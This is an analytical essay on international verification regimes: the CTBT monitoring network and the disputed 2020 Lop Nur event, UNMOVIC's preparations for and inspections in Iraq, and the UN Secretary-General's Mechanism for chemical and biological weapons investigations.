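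By October 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to Namib Times' *Nuclear Monitoring Exercise Puts Erongo in Global Spotlight* (2026). CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) reports that Tonga, the latest state to ratify, did so on 7 July and completed ratification across the Pacific region. This did not bring the treaty closer to entry into force, because Tonga is not one of the 44 states that must ratify first. Thirty-five of those 44 have ratified. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Russia and the United States have signed but not ratified, and India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed.

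Russia ratified the treaty in 2000 and withdrew its ratification in November 2023. President Putin presented this as matching the United States, which signed in 1996 and has never ratified. The number of states that must still ratify before the treaty can enter into force rose from eight to nine. Russia needed only a domestic law to withdraw its ratification. If the treaty had been in force, Russia could have left only by giving six months' notice and naming the extraordinary events that threatened its supreme interests. Russia remains a signatory, so it still has a limited duty not to undermine the treaty, and it still hosts monitoring stations.

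The treaty provides no real remedy against a holdout. Because it had not entered into force three years after opening for signature, the ratifying states may hold conferences to decide by consensus how to speed up ratification. They held the fourteenth in New York in September 2025. The conferences can appeal to the nine states whose ratification is still needed but cannot drop any of them from the list of required states, and the treaty can be amended only after it enters into force. The willing states could agree to apply the treaty provisionally among themselves, but compulsory inspections would then cover states such as Fiji and Finland and not China, Russia or the United States.

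### Building the network early

The signatories set up a Preparatory Commission by a resolution of 19 November 1996. Its main task is to have the verification system ready when the treaty enters into force, as the treaty requires. Nobody could build stations in Antarctica and on remote islands in the 180 days between the last required ratification and entry into force, so construction had to start early. Under its mandate, the Commission also operates the stations and the data centre provisionally. The treaty itself is not being applied provisionally, so no state has yet accepted its inspection duties.

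All signatories belong to the Commission, including the six that still have to ratify. People usually call it the CTBTO, after the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization, although that organisation will not legally exist until the treaty enters into force. Its secretariat opened in Vienna in March 1997 and had 325 staff on fixed-term contracts at the end of 2025, according to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

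When complete, the International Monitoring System will have 337 facilities in 89 countries. The secretariat certifies a facility once it meets the technical specifications, and had certified 307 by the end of 2025.

| Facilities | What they detect or do | Planned | Certified by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic stations | Shock waves in the ground | 170 | 155 |
| Hydroacoustic stations | Sound waves in the oceans | 11 | 11 |
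| Infrasound stations | Very low-frequency sound in the air | 60 | 54 |
| Radionuclide stations | Radioactive particles and, at some sites, radioactive gases | 80 | 73 |
| Radionuclide laboratories | Analyse samples from the radionuclide stations | 16 | 14 |

The seismic, hydroacoustic and infrasound stations can detect a release of energy and show roughly where and when it happened. Radioactive debris is the direct evidence that an explosion was nuclear. An underground test may trap the particles, so gases that seep out through the rock, especially xenon, are particularly important. Gas detection is one of the less complete parts of the network. The treaty provides for 40 systems, and the secretariat had certified 26.

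The stations send their data over a closed communications network to the International Data Centre in Vienna, which analyses them and distributes the raw data and the results. By mid-2025, the CTBTO had about 2,000 authorised users in 153 signatory states. The treaty leaves it to its parties, not the centre, to judge whether a state has carried out a nuclear test, so the centre can supply the same data to governments that will disagree about how to interpret them.

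The legal footing in the host countries is less secure. Of the 89 host states, 50 have signed an agreement with the Commission on how it may maintain and upgrade the stations, and 42 of these agreements are in force. They exempt equipment from taxes and customs duties, for example, so that a spare part is not held at the border for weeks. Elsewhere the Commission depends more on the host's goodwill, which has worked better than one might expect. China, which has not ratified the treaty, gained another certified infrasound station in 2025, and Chinese experts helped the secretariat test inspection equipment.

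The signatories pay for all this through annual dues. The budget was about $139 million in 2025, and the total from 1997 to 2025 was roughly $3.1 billion, about 80 percent of which went to verification. Host states must pay to run the 120 auxiliary seismic stations, which back up the 50 primary ones, and some cannot afford it. The EU, Germany, Italy and Kazakhstan help keep stations in poorer countries working.

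Funding has become tighter. By the end of 2025 the Commission had collected about 84 percent of that year's dues, down from about 94 percent a year earlier, and only 104 states had paid in full. It kept the 2026 budget at the same nominal amount, which inflation will erode. Equipment from the early years is wearing out. The secretariat has extended the life of major components but warns in its annual report that it cannot keep running them past their useful life. The signatories gave up $12.4 million of an earlier surplus, most of it to maintain the stations. *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (The Brussels Times, August 2026) described funding problems as a threat to the monitoring effort.

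### What the network recorded in North Korea

North Korea announced six nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017, and the network detected all of them. Twenty-two seismic stations helped locate the first, a magnitude 4.1 event in October 2006, and 189 helped locate the sixth, a magnitude 6.1 event in September 2017. The area within which analysts placed the explosion shrank from 880 to 109 square kilometres. CTBTO attributes the improvement to both the additional stations and the greater force of the last test. Governments received the data almost immediately and the reviewed analysis on schedule.

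These were relatively easy cases, because North Korea wanted the world to know about its tests and announced them. They show that the network can locate a test of ordinary size within an area that inspectors could search, but not how well it would perform if a state tested at very low yield and tried to hide it, which is when an inspection would matter most.

### What governments cannot use yet

Besides the monitoring network, the treaty provides three means of verification: voluntary confidence-building measures, such as telling other states about large chemical explosions in mines; consultation and clarification; and on-site inspection. States can talk to each other or invite visitors at any time, but until the treaty enters into force, no state can require another to answer within a deadline or to admit inspectors.

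Through consultation and clarification, a state party worried about an event may ask the suspected state to explain it. Under Article IV, the suspected state must reply within 48 hours. The requesting state can also go through the organisation's director-general or its Executive Council, a body of 51 states parties. The treaty encourages governments to try this before they ask for an inspection but does not require it.

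Any state party may request an inspection on the basis of data from the network, its own technical evidence or both. The inspection's only purpose is to establish whether a nuclear explosion took place in breach of the treaty and to gather facts that could help identify who was responsible. Article IV and the treaty's Protocol set tight deadlines.

| Step | Time limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The suspected state explains the event | 72 hours after the director-general asks | None |
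| The Council decides on the request | 96 hours after receiving it | At least 30 of 51 members must vote in favour |
| Inspectors arrive in the country | 6 days after the Council receives the request | None |
| Inspectors send a progress report | 25 days after approval | The inspection continues unless at least 26 members vote within 72 hours to stop it |
| Inspectors drill for samples | During the inspection | At least 26 members must vote in favour |
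| The inspection ends | 60 days after approval | At least 26 members may extend it by up to 70 days |

The search area must be continuous, no larger than 1,000 square kilometres and no more than 50 kilometres across in any direction. The inspected state cannot refuse the inspection, though it may protect secrets unrelated to nuclear testing.

No state has a veto in the Executive Council, so China or Russia could not block an inspection alone. Winning 30 votes would still be hard, because an abstention has the same effect as a vote against, and 22 hesitant governments could defeat a request. Once an inspection has begun, its opponents need the votes to stop it. Under the rule for the progress report, the inspection continues if the members cannot agree. This default resembles the reverse veto in the Iran deal, but the drafters did not extend it to the decision to start an inspection.

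### The alleged Chinese test of 22 June 2020

The gap between the monitors that work and the inspections that cannot start became important on 6 February 2026, when Thomas DiNanno, the US undersecretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. DiNanno also accused China of preparing tests with yields of hundreds of tons and of hiding its explosions by "decoupling", or setting them off in a large underground cavity that muffles the shock. According to *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026), Washington had never before directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory. China called the charge groundless and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing, which President Trump had announced the previous October.

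The head of the CTBTO's secretariat responded the same day. *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026) said that on the day in question the network had detected no event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that later analysis had not changed this finding.

On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at the Lop Nur test site in western China, 720 kilometres away. Al Arabiya's *US reveals new details of alleged Chinese nuclear test* (2026) quotes him as saying there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. In a second statement that day, Floyd (2026) confirmed that the network had recorded two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart, at 9:18 GMT. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about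 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were "far below that level". Floyd concluded that these data alone could not establish the cause with confidence.

*Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) finds it unclear why the CTBTO waited eleven days after its first statement to disclose the two events. The two statements are compatible, because a signal can be too small to classify as either an explosion or an earthquake. But someone who read only the first could easily have concluded that the stations had recorded nothing. The CTBTO would have done better to mention the signals at once.

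NORSAR, the Norwegian seismology foundation, examined the event independently. It found compressional waves that were strong compared with the shear waves, a pattern that can point to an explosion. But small earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when the analysis depends on one good station, as it did here. NORSAR also could not locate the event precisely, and it said it could not "confirm or refute" the allegation.

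Osugi reports NORSAR's estimate that the event was equivalent to 3 to 15 tonnes of TNT. Liang cites a 2012 study by the US National Academies of Sciences, according to which setting off an explosion in a rock cavity, known as decoupling, reduces its apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. If China did test in such a cavity, the true yield would be 60 to 600 tonnes. The signal is therefore equally consistent with a weapons test of some military use and with no test at all.

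No other government or intelligence service had confirmed the allegation by 17 February, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) by the Polish policy institute PISM. In *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, the German policy institute SWP accepts that the seismic evidence is inconclusive but argues that Germany should take the accusation seriously, partly because China has offered no convincing explanation.

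Better analysis may improve detection without any change in the law. Seismologists can compare a faint signal with recordings of earlier events from the same place, a method called waveform cross-correlation. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, explains that progress since 2020 makes it possible to find events that the data centre's routine processing missed at the time. But Kitov considers the network's threshold too high to detect a decoupled weapon-sized explosion. A more sensitive network would also record many more small earthquakes and mining blasts, and governments would want explanations for some of them.

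### Whether the missing steps would have settled it

If the treaty had been in force for both countries, the United States could have asked China in the summer of 2020 what had happened. China would have had 48 hours to answer, and a flat denial would have counted as an answer. The procedure would still have been useful, because China would have had to choose between offering evidence, such as records from its own seismic stations, and giving the Council a reason to suspect it. Osugi also suggests that China could have given advance notice of large explosions as a confidence-building measure. This probably would not have helped, because the measure covers explosions of 300 tonnes or more, which would have produced a far larger signal.

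An inspection could have produced much better evidence, but only if the United States had requested it quickly. Inspectors would look for aftershocks, disturbed ground and radioactive gases. Argon-37, which forms when neutrons from an explosion strike calcium in the surrounding rock, has a half-life of 35 days, and the most useful xenon isotopes decay faster. By the time of DiNanno's speech, more than five and a half years after the event, both gases would have decayed away. Aftershocks continued for years after North Korea's last test, but that explosion was far more powerful. In 2026 inspectors would have depended mainly on finding an old cavity or tunnel and drilling into it.

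They would also have needed to know where to look. Floyd's two positions are almost 60 kilometres apart, so no single inspection area could include both. Osugi puts them well over 100 kilometres from the Lop Nur test site, where the explosion took place according to the American account. All these positions are uncertain because so few stations recorded the event. The United States might have had satellite images or other intelligence that pointed to a particular tunnel, but it would probably have had to share some of this with the Council to win 30 votes.

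An inspection in July 2020 was the step most likely to resolve the accusation that China had conducted a nuclear test. It would have had a fair chance of proving a test in a known tunnel but a poor chance of proving that no test had occurred, since inspectors might have searched the wrong place. Traces of a very small nuclear experiment could also have led to a legal dispute. The treaty does not define exactly when an experiment becomes a nuclear explosion, according to *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. The United States holds that any self-sustaining chain reaction counts, but that threshold is technically difficult to measure.

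Floyd (2026), in *Statement from Dr. Robert Floyd*, suggested to the Conference on Disarmament that governments could take voluntary steps before the treaty enters into force and pay for a more sensitive network. China, for example, could invite foreign experts to Lop Nur without waiting for any country to ratify. But a state that had tested in secret would be the least likely to invite them, which is why the treaty makes inspections compulsory.

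### Keeping inspectors ready

The CTBTO has been preparing for inspections since 1997 and calls its trainees "surrogate inspectors" because it cannot appoint real ones yet. At the end of 2025, about 240 people from 74 states were on the roster or in training. Most are experts who were nominated by governments and have other jobs. To keep their skills from fading, the secretariat requires everyone on the roster to take a refresher course, and they lose their "rostered" status until they pass two timed tests.

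The CTBTO has held three large field exercises to test whether all the parts work together. The first was at the former Soviet test site at Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan, in 2008, the second near the Dead Sea in Jordan in 2014, and the third in Namibia in 2026. Before the third, the secretariat ran a series of smaller exercises, ending in 2024 with one in the mountains of Hungary. The Hungarian exercise exposed problems in logistics, communications, safety and the use of inspection techniques, and the secretariat has been working through them since.

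Even an exercise needs a host government's consent. Sri Lanka was due to host the third large one in 2025 but told the Commission that February that it no longer could. The secretariat returned to an offer Namibia had made in 2022, checked that the proposed site was still suitable, and postponed the exercise to 2026. This stretched the gap since the previous exercise, in Jordan, to twelve years, long enough for many participants to have moved on.

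Xinhua's *Namibia hosts first African nuclear test verification exercise* (2026) gives the exercise's dates as 10 October to 20 November. About 250 experts took part, and the CTBTO sent around 150 tonnes of equipment by sea and air. Hartman (2026), in *N$150m nuclear field exercise kicks off in Erongo*, put the cost at 150 million Namibian dollars and the search area at about 900 square kilometres, close to the maximum the treaty allows. The terrain included desert, rocky hills, dry riverbeds and soil naturally rich in uranium, where inspectors have to distinguish natural radiation from the traces of an explosion.

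The organisers invented a suspected test, created artificial data and hid evidence in the search area without using any nuclear material. One group played the inspectors, another the inspected state, and a third the governments that had asked for the inspection. Russia is holding up the treaty's entry into force, but Russians took part in the exercise alongside participants from more than 60 countries, Floyd said in Kommersant's interview *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026).

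External evaluators followed the Namibian exercise, and the CTBTO's work programme for 2026 and 2027 includes a review of the results. No exercise can test whether 30 governments would vote to inspect a nuclear power. The organisers of this one also spent more than a year preparing and sent part of the equipment by ship, whereas real inspectors would have to arrive within six days of the request. The secretariat has bought aircraft cargo units to help them meet that deadline. An instrument for measuring argon-37 was still being designed at the end of 2025. The states have not yet finished the inspectors' manual, and the secretariat is still drawing up a plan for full readiness at entry into force. It would have at least 180 days after the last ratification to finish preparing.

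### Does a working network remove the pressure to ratify?

The signatories may have made it easier for some of them never to ratify the treaty by setting up its monitoring network and Commission first. China, Russia and the United States already receive the network's data and help govern the Commission. Ratifying would add a binding ban and the risk of inspections on their own territory. A government that mainly wants to know whether its rivals are testing may reasonably decide that it already has most of what the treaty offers. The IPPNW history, which strongly supports the treaty, describes it as "still functioning", and this reassuring view could encourage further delay.

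Floyd replies that the network was "never meant to stand alone". It cannot determine the origin of every small event it records, so the treaty adds clarification and inspections for cases that remain uncertain. The Chinese case supports this. The stations picked up a signal, the best analysts could not explain it, and the procedure for finding out was unavailable. That episode gives governments that care about very small tests more reason to ratify.

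The history of the holdouts also gives little support to the objection that a working network weakens the pressure to ratify. When the US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, the network was only beginning to take shape. The lack of a working network put no pressure on opponents to ratify and let them argue that nobody could verify the ban. Russia ratified when the network was new and withdrew its ratification when the network was nearly complete, but it cited American policy as the reason. India, Pakistan and North Korea have never signed, and access to the data has not persuaded them to.

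Supporters sometimes overstate what the network has achieved. Floyd points out that states carried out more than 2,000 nuclear explosions in the fifty years before the treaty opened for signature and have announced fewer than a dozen in the thirty years since. Monitoring probably contributed to this decline, because it makes a large test very hard to hide. But the end of the Cold War and the voluntary halts declared by the main nuclear powers also reduced testing, and the CTBT did not stop North Korea from testing. The network also cannot prevent a government from testing openly. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, as Lederer reported in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026).

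The signatories could have put more pressure on the holdouts by giving data only to states that ratify, perhaps after a grace period of ten years. This would have made ratification more valuable, but it would also have given China, Russia and the United States a reason to stop paying their dues and disconnect the stations on their territory. The network would then have been weakest in the countries with the largest nuclear arsenals.

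## The UN weapons inspectors kept ready for Iraq, 1999 to 2003

Iraq kept UN weapons inspectors out for nearly four years, although the Security Council had given them a binding right to go anywhere in the country at any time. This right was already in force, unlike the test ban's right of inspection, and only Iraq's refusal kept it dormant.

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The IAEA handled the nuclear part, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), handled the rest. The inspectors left in December 1998, just before the United States and the United Kingdom bombed Iraq for obstructing inspections, and Iraq did not let UNSCOM return.

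On 17 December 1999 the Council adopted Resolution 1284, which replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstained. Iraq's consent was not legally required, but inspectors could not work there safely against the government's will, so in practice the trigger was Iraq's acceptance. Iraq replied that it had already disarmed. According to Disarmament Diplomacy's *No Movement over UNMOVIC* (2000), it insisted that the Council lift all sanctions immediately and unconditionally, as China, France and Russia had predicted when they abstained.

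### Preparing for a country they could not enter

After Russia rejected the first candidate to lead UNMOVIC, the Council agreed on Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who started work on 1 March 2000. Blix could appoint staff without the Council approving each name. Russia and China therefore could not keep UNMOVIC unstaffed, which they later did to the expert panel on Iran.

UNMOVIC's funding was also secure. According to *Observations and Lessons Learned*, the inspectors' own review, UNSCOM started without an approved budget and relied on donations and frozen Iraqi assets. From 1996 it received 0.8 percent of the revenue from Iraq's UN-authorized oil sales, and UNMOVIC inherited this income. Iraq was paying for inspectors it refused to admit, and could have cut off the money only by stopping its own oil exports.

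Governments had lent UNSCOM most of its experts and paid their salaries, which fed the suspicion that it worked for American intelligence. UNMOVIC hired its own people on UN contracts. Governments could give it intelligence but were to receive none in return, as UNMOVIC's *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) explains.

UNMOVIC's *Organizational plan for the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission* (2000) proposed recruiting staff in two steps. A core staff would start in New York at once, and full recruitment would follow when needed. Other experts would train, return to their ordinary jobs, and stay on a roster from which UNMOVIC could call them up. The first course, in July 2000, lasted a month and had 44 participants. They studied Iraq's weapons programmes, inspection techniques, their legal rights, safety, and Iraqi history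 and culture. UNSCOM, by contrast, had given its chief inspectors three days of training and left everyone else to learn on the job.

UNMOVIC's quarterly reports to the Council, from UNMOVIC's *Third quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2000) onwards, record how both groups grew.

| End of month | Professional staff in New York | Trained experts on the roster |
|---|---|---|
| November 2000 | 43 | 23 |
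| November 2001 | 46 | 180 |
| May 2002 | 58 | 230 |
| August 2002 | 63 | 220 |
| November 2002 | 73 | 267 |

The core staff hardly grew until the spring of 2002, when talks with Iraq made inspections more likely and the Council gave UNMOVIC extra work checking Iraq's import contracts. Trainees could wait years for a call, so UNMOVIC sent them a newsletter and invited some back for advanced courses.

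UNMOVIC put off the most expensive preparations. Its *Fourth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001) calls it unreasonable to sign helicopter contracts or hire a large field staff while Iraq showed no sign of cooperating. In 2002 UNMOVIC bought enough gas masks, seals and satellite phones for training, and asked suppliers how long the full quantities would take to deliver. This was a sensible way to save money, because chartering a helicopter takes much less time than training a biological weapons inspector.

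Much of the work in New York concerned UNSCOM's archive. UNSCOM had divided well over a million documents among its specialist sections, according to UNMOVIC's *Sixth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001). The new staff catalogued some 13,000 aerial photographs and began scanning the papers into a single searchable system. By August 2002 it held just over 30,000 records, so a large part of the archive had probably not been added yet.

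The staff also bought commercial satellite images and compared them with UNSCOM's photographs to find new construction. UNMOVIC's *Seventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2001) adds that the staff used the images to draw site diagrams for future inspection teams. Research institutes in the United States and France searched published sources for UNMOVIC, and several governments supplied pictures from their satellites.

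Resolution 1284 required UNMOVIC to draw up a list of the "key remaining disarmament tasks" within 60 days of starting work in Iraq. Its analysts went back to the original records instead of simply adopting UNSCOM's conclusions. They identified the gaps in Iraq's account of its weapons and grouped related gaps into clusters. They could not finish the list of tasks without visiting the sites, but they could show Iraq what sort of evidence would close a gap. At talks in Vienna in July 2002, they presented two examples, the destruction of Scud missile fuel and the fate of Iraq's 122-millimetre rocket warheads.

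### What decayed in the meantime

About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000, before UNMOVIC had hired its own. In June 2001 UNMOVIC's spokesman told RFE/RL (2001) that most of UNSCOM's monitoring equipment had become obsolete.

The inspectors' knowledge of Iraq declined the most. Iraq stopped reporting its imports and stopped sending the declarations it owed every six months on dual-use equipment, which has both civilian and military uses. Exporting countries still reported their sales, so UNMOVIC often knew that a machine had gone to Iraq but not which factory had it. Satellite images could show a new building but not what was inside. UNMOVIC warned in its sixth quarterly report that the gap in inspections since 1998 might have created disarmament issues nobody knew about.

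While the inspectors were away, Iraq developed the Al Samoud 2, a missile that exceeded the permitted range. It also imported missile engines in breach of the arms embargo and repaired rocket-motor casting chambers that UNSCOM had disabled. UNMOVIC concluded in its review that monitoring had halted Iraq's secret missile projects of 1992 and 1993, and that Iraq resumed banned missile work only after the inspectors had left. The training programme preserved the ability to inspect, but it could not deter violations as inspectors in the country had.

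### From acceptance to the first inspection

Iraq and the UN held three rounds of talks between March and July 2002. Iraq wanted to begin with a joint review of what remained unresolved. UNMOVIC refused because Resolution 1284 required it to make that assessment itself, after working in Iraq. UNMOVIC's *Tenth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002), dated 3 September, records that Iraq had still not invited the inspectors. On 12 September President George W. Bush challenged the UN General Assembly to enforce its resolutions on Iraq. Iraq accepted the inspectors four days later.

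| Date | Step | Days since Resolution 1284 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 September 2002 | Iraq agrees to admit inspectors without conditions | 1,004 |
| 8 November 2002 | The Council adopts Resolution 1441 | 1,057 |
| 18 November 2002 | An advance team of about 30 reaches Baghdad | 1,067 |
| 25 November 2002 | The first 11 UNMOVIC inspectors arrive | 1,074 |
| 27 November 2002 | Inspections resume | 1,076 |
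| 18 March 2003 | The inspectors withdraw | 1,187 |

UNMOVIC's *Eleventh quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2002) describes the steps between Iraq's acceptance of inspections and the first visit. Blix and the head of the IAEA, Mohamed ElBaradei, met Iraqi officials in Vienna to settle practical matters, and Iraq handed over its overdue declarations. The inspectors then set out the arrangements in a letter and asked Iraq to confirm them. Iraq's replies left some points open, so the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1441, which made the letter's terms binding.

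The resolution also gave the inspectors new powers, including the right to interview Iraqis inside or outside the country without officials present. Iraq had seven days to confirm that it would comply and 30 days to declare all its weapons programmes. UNMOVIC had to resume inspections within 45 days. It did so after 19, which it could hardly have done if it had still needed to find and train inspectors.

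By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC had 202 staff from 60 countries in Iraq, including 84 inspectors, according to UNMOVIC's *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). It also had eight helicopters, a laboratory in Baghdad and a second office in Mosul. American U-2 and French Mirage aircraft had begun surveillance flights for it. Before the inspectors withdrew, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of them new to inspectors, and the IAEA carried out 237 inspections at 148 sites, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003).

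UNMOVIC's preparations had gaps. Three months after the first inspection, the surveillance cameras were still in Cyprus awaiting shipment. The people who ran inspections and those who analysed the results were in separate divisions, which competed for the few experienced staff. UNMOVIC never had enough interpreters who understood both the technology and the jargon of Iraqi engineers.

### What they found, and what the Iraq Survey Group found later

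Iraq gave the inspectors prompt access in nearly every case, and they saw no convincing evidence that it knew where they were going next. They found no sign that Iraq had continued or resumed its weapons of mass destruction programmes, as Blix told the Council (United Nations, *UN Inspectors Found No Evidence of Prohibited Weapons Programmes*, 2003). The IAEA found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme.

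The inspectors' main discovery was that Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missiles could fly farther than permitted. Iraq had itself declared the missiles and provided test data showing this. UNMOVIC asked a panel of international experts to assess the design, then ruled the missiles illegal and ordered Iraq to destroy them. Iraq had destroyed about 70 under supervision when the inspectors left. The inspectors also found a small number of empty chemical warheads, apparently made before 1990.

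The inspectors made little progress on the old questions. Iraq said it had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, without witnesses and with few records. In early 2003 it dug up the remains of bombs at the declared site. With earlier finds, these accounted for 128 of the 157 bombs Iraq said it had destroyed there, and the liquid in two of them tested positive for anthrax. The excavation made Iraq's account more believable, but it could not show how much anthrax Iraq had produced. Private interviews might have helped, but UNMOVIC obtained only 14 of the 54 it requested, and Blix doubted that anyone could speak freely under Saddam Hussein's government.

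After the invasion, the United States sent its own search organisation, the Iraq Survey Group, which had more than a thousand staff. It could question captured officials and search without hindrance. Its head, Charles Duelfer, presented its final report in 2004. The report concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons when the war began. Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 and ended its nuclear programme the same year. The group found only small numbers of old chemical munitions.

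The UN inspectors' main finding was therefore right, although they reached it in less than four months and with far fewer people. The Survey Group learned more about Saddam Hussein's intentions. It concluded that he hoped to rebuild some weapons programmes once sanctions ended, and it found plans for missiles with much longer ranges than the Al Samoud 2. Inspectors who visit factories cannot easily find out what a ruler intends to do years later, though regular visits would have made such plans harder to carry out.

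### Why Iraq let them in

Those who credit the threat of force can point to the timing. UNMOVIC declared itself ready in August 2001, but Iraq refused inspections for another year, until the United States began openly preparing for war. Iraq's cooperation improved as American troops gathered in the Gulf. For example, it accepted surveillance flights on 10 February 2003 after weeks of argument. The inspectors largely share this view. They wrote in their review that military, economic and political pressure must back inspections, and that even limited success was uncertain without it.

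The other explanation gives more weight to diplomacy and to the inspectorate. Iraq had been discussing inspections with the UN since March 2002, six months before Bush's speech. Iraq had complained about spying, so UNMOVIC drew its staff from many countries and employed them on UN contracts, which made it easier for Iraq to back down. The Security Council then passed Resolution 1441 unanimously, leaving Iraq with no permanent member to protect it. Force had also failed before. After the bombing of December 1998, neither UNSCOM nor UNMOVIC carried out inspections in Iraq for four years.

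The threat of force probably explains Iraq's decision to readmit inspectors better than UNMOVIC's preparations do, because the talks had stalled by August 2002 and little else changed before Iraq made its offer on 16 September. But a threat works only if the other side can avoid attack by complying, and Iraq could comply by admitting inspectors who were ready to come. Without UNMOVIC, the Security Council would have had to create an inspectorate while American forces were already deploying. UNMOVIC's preparations allowed inspections to begin quickly and made Iraq's offer easy to test.

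The threat also shortened the time available, because the troops in the Gulf were not going to wait for months. On 7 March, UNMOVIC's chairman estimated that the key remaining tasks would take that long even if Iraq cooperated (Blix, 2003, *Oral introduction of the 12th quarterly report of UNMOVIC*).

### A decision the inspectors did not control

The inspectorate did the job it had prepared for, but its findings did not determine whether there would be a war. The United States and its allies made that decision outside the Council, without a new resolution authorising force. The UN withdrew its staff on 18 March, and the attack began the next day. Boese points out in *Unfinished Business in Iraq* that UNMOVIC and the IAEA presented their lists of remaining disarmament tasks to the Council on 19 March, when they no longer had inspectors in Iraq.

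The resolutions gave the inspectors' findings little power to prevent the 2003 invasion. Resolution 1284 offered Iraq relief from sanctions if it cooperated, and Resolution 1441 threatened "serious consequences" if it did not. Neither stated how many clean inspections would be enough or required any government to delay military action while inspections continued.

The results were easier to dismiss because Iraq had to prove that it no longer possessed weapons it had once declared or was suspected of making. Governments that favoured war could treat each missing document as a sign of concealment, and they could cite UNMOVIC's own long list of unresolved issues. Blix warned the Council in June against assuming that a weapon existed "just because it is unaccounted for". The inspectors' review later called proving a negative "a recipe for enduring difficulties and unending inspections". Longer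 inspections might have persuaded undecided governments, but they probably would not have changed minds in Washington, where officials already distrusted Iraq's denials.

### The end of UNMOVIC

UNMOVIC continued for four more years but did not return to Iraq. The American-led search teams did not ask for its help or its archive. UNMOVIC stored equipment in Cyprus and kept a reduced staff, but experts resigned as the Council put off a decision on its future. UN News' *Iraq* quotes a warning from an UNMOVIC report that experienced experts, "once dispersed, were difficult to reassemble at short notice".

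The Security Council ended UNMOVIC's mandate on 29 June 2007 by 14 votes to none, relying on assurances that Iraq's known weapons were gone (United Nations, *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors' Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1*, 2007). Russia abstained because the United States and the United Kingdom had not agreed to give the Council the parts of the Duelfer report relevant to UNMOVIC's work, according to the US Mission to the UN's *Security Council Votes to Terminate UNMOVIC*. The leftover money went to Iraq's development, and the Council placed the archive under strict control because it could help someone build the same weapons.

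Blix had proposed in 2003 that the UN keep the team to inspect for biological weapons and missiles, which no international inspectorate covered, but the Council did not take this up. The team left behind a compendium of more than a thousand pages, which its staff wrote partly to help any future UN inspectorate, and people with experience who had gone back to other jobs. One of them, the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström, led the UN's chemical weapons investigation in Syria in 2013.

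## The UN chemical weapons investigation revived for Syria in 2013

Sellström's team worked under the Secretary-General's Mechanism, a procedure for investigating alleged chemical and biological attacks. Nobody had used it since 1992. It is easy to activate, because any member state can ask for an investigation and the Secretary-General alone decides whether to open one. But the UN keeps no inspectors on staff for this purpose, and it cannot send a team into a country without that country's consent.

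### A mandate without inspectors

The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but sets up no body to investigate breaches. The UN improvised during the Iran-Iraq war, and in 1984 a special mission confirmed the use of chemical weapons (UNMOVIC, 2005). In November 1987 the General Assembly established a regular procedure for such investigations, known as the Secretary-General's Mechanism. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which looks after the Mechanism, summarises the founding texts in *Key Documents for the Secretary-General’s Mechanism*. The Assembly asked the Secretary-General to investigate reports from any member state and to keep lists of experts nominated by governments. In August 1988 the Security Council encouraged prompt investigations and promised to consider measures if anyone used chemical weapons again. A group of experts wrote detailed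 guidelines in 1989, which the Assembly endorsed a year later.

*The Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use* (Smidovich, 2021) explains that when a state reports an attack, the Secretary-General reviews the evidence and decides whether to send a team. Neither the Assembly nor the Council votes on the decision, so neither Russia nor the United States can veto an investigation. The mechanism's weakness is access, because the Assembly only requested investigations and the Council only encouraged them, and neither ordered states to let investigators in.

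UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* describes three lists that take the place of a permanent inspectorate. They contain qualified experts who would go into the field, consultants who would advise on running the mission, and laboratories that would test samples.

Under the current guidelines, the UN investigated alleged chemical attacks in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992, according to UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations of the Secretary-General’s Mechanism*. More than twenty years then passed without another investigation, partly because the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997 and created an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which took over chemical cases in member states. This left the Mechanism with biological attacks and with chemical attacks in the few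 countries outside the Convention, such as Syria.

The UN made some updates to the investigation mechanism while it was dormant. Experts revised the technical appendices on biology in 2007, and the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed in January 2011 to support future investigations. In September 2012, six months before the Syria investigation began, the UN and the OPCW agreed on how they would work together.

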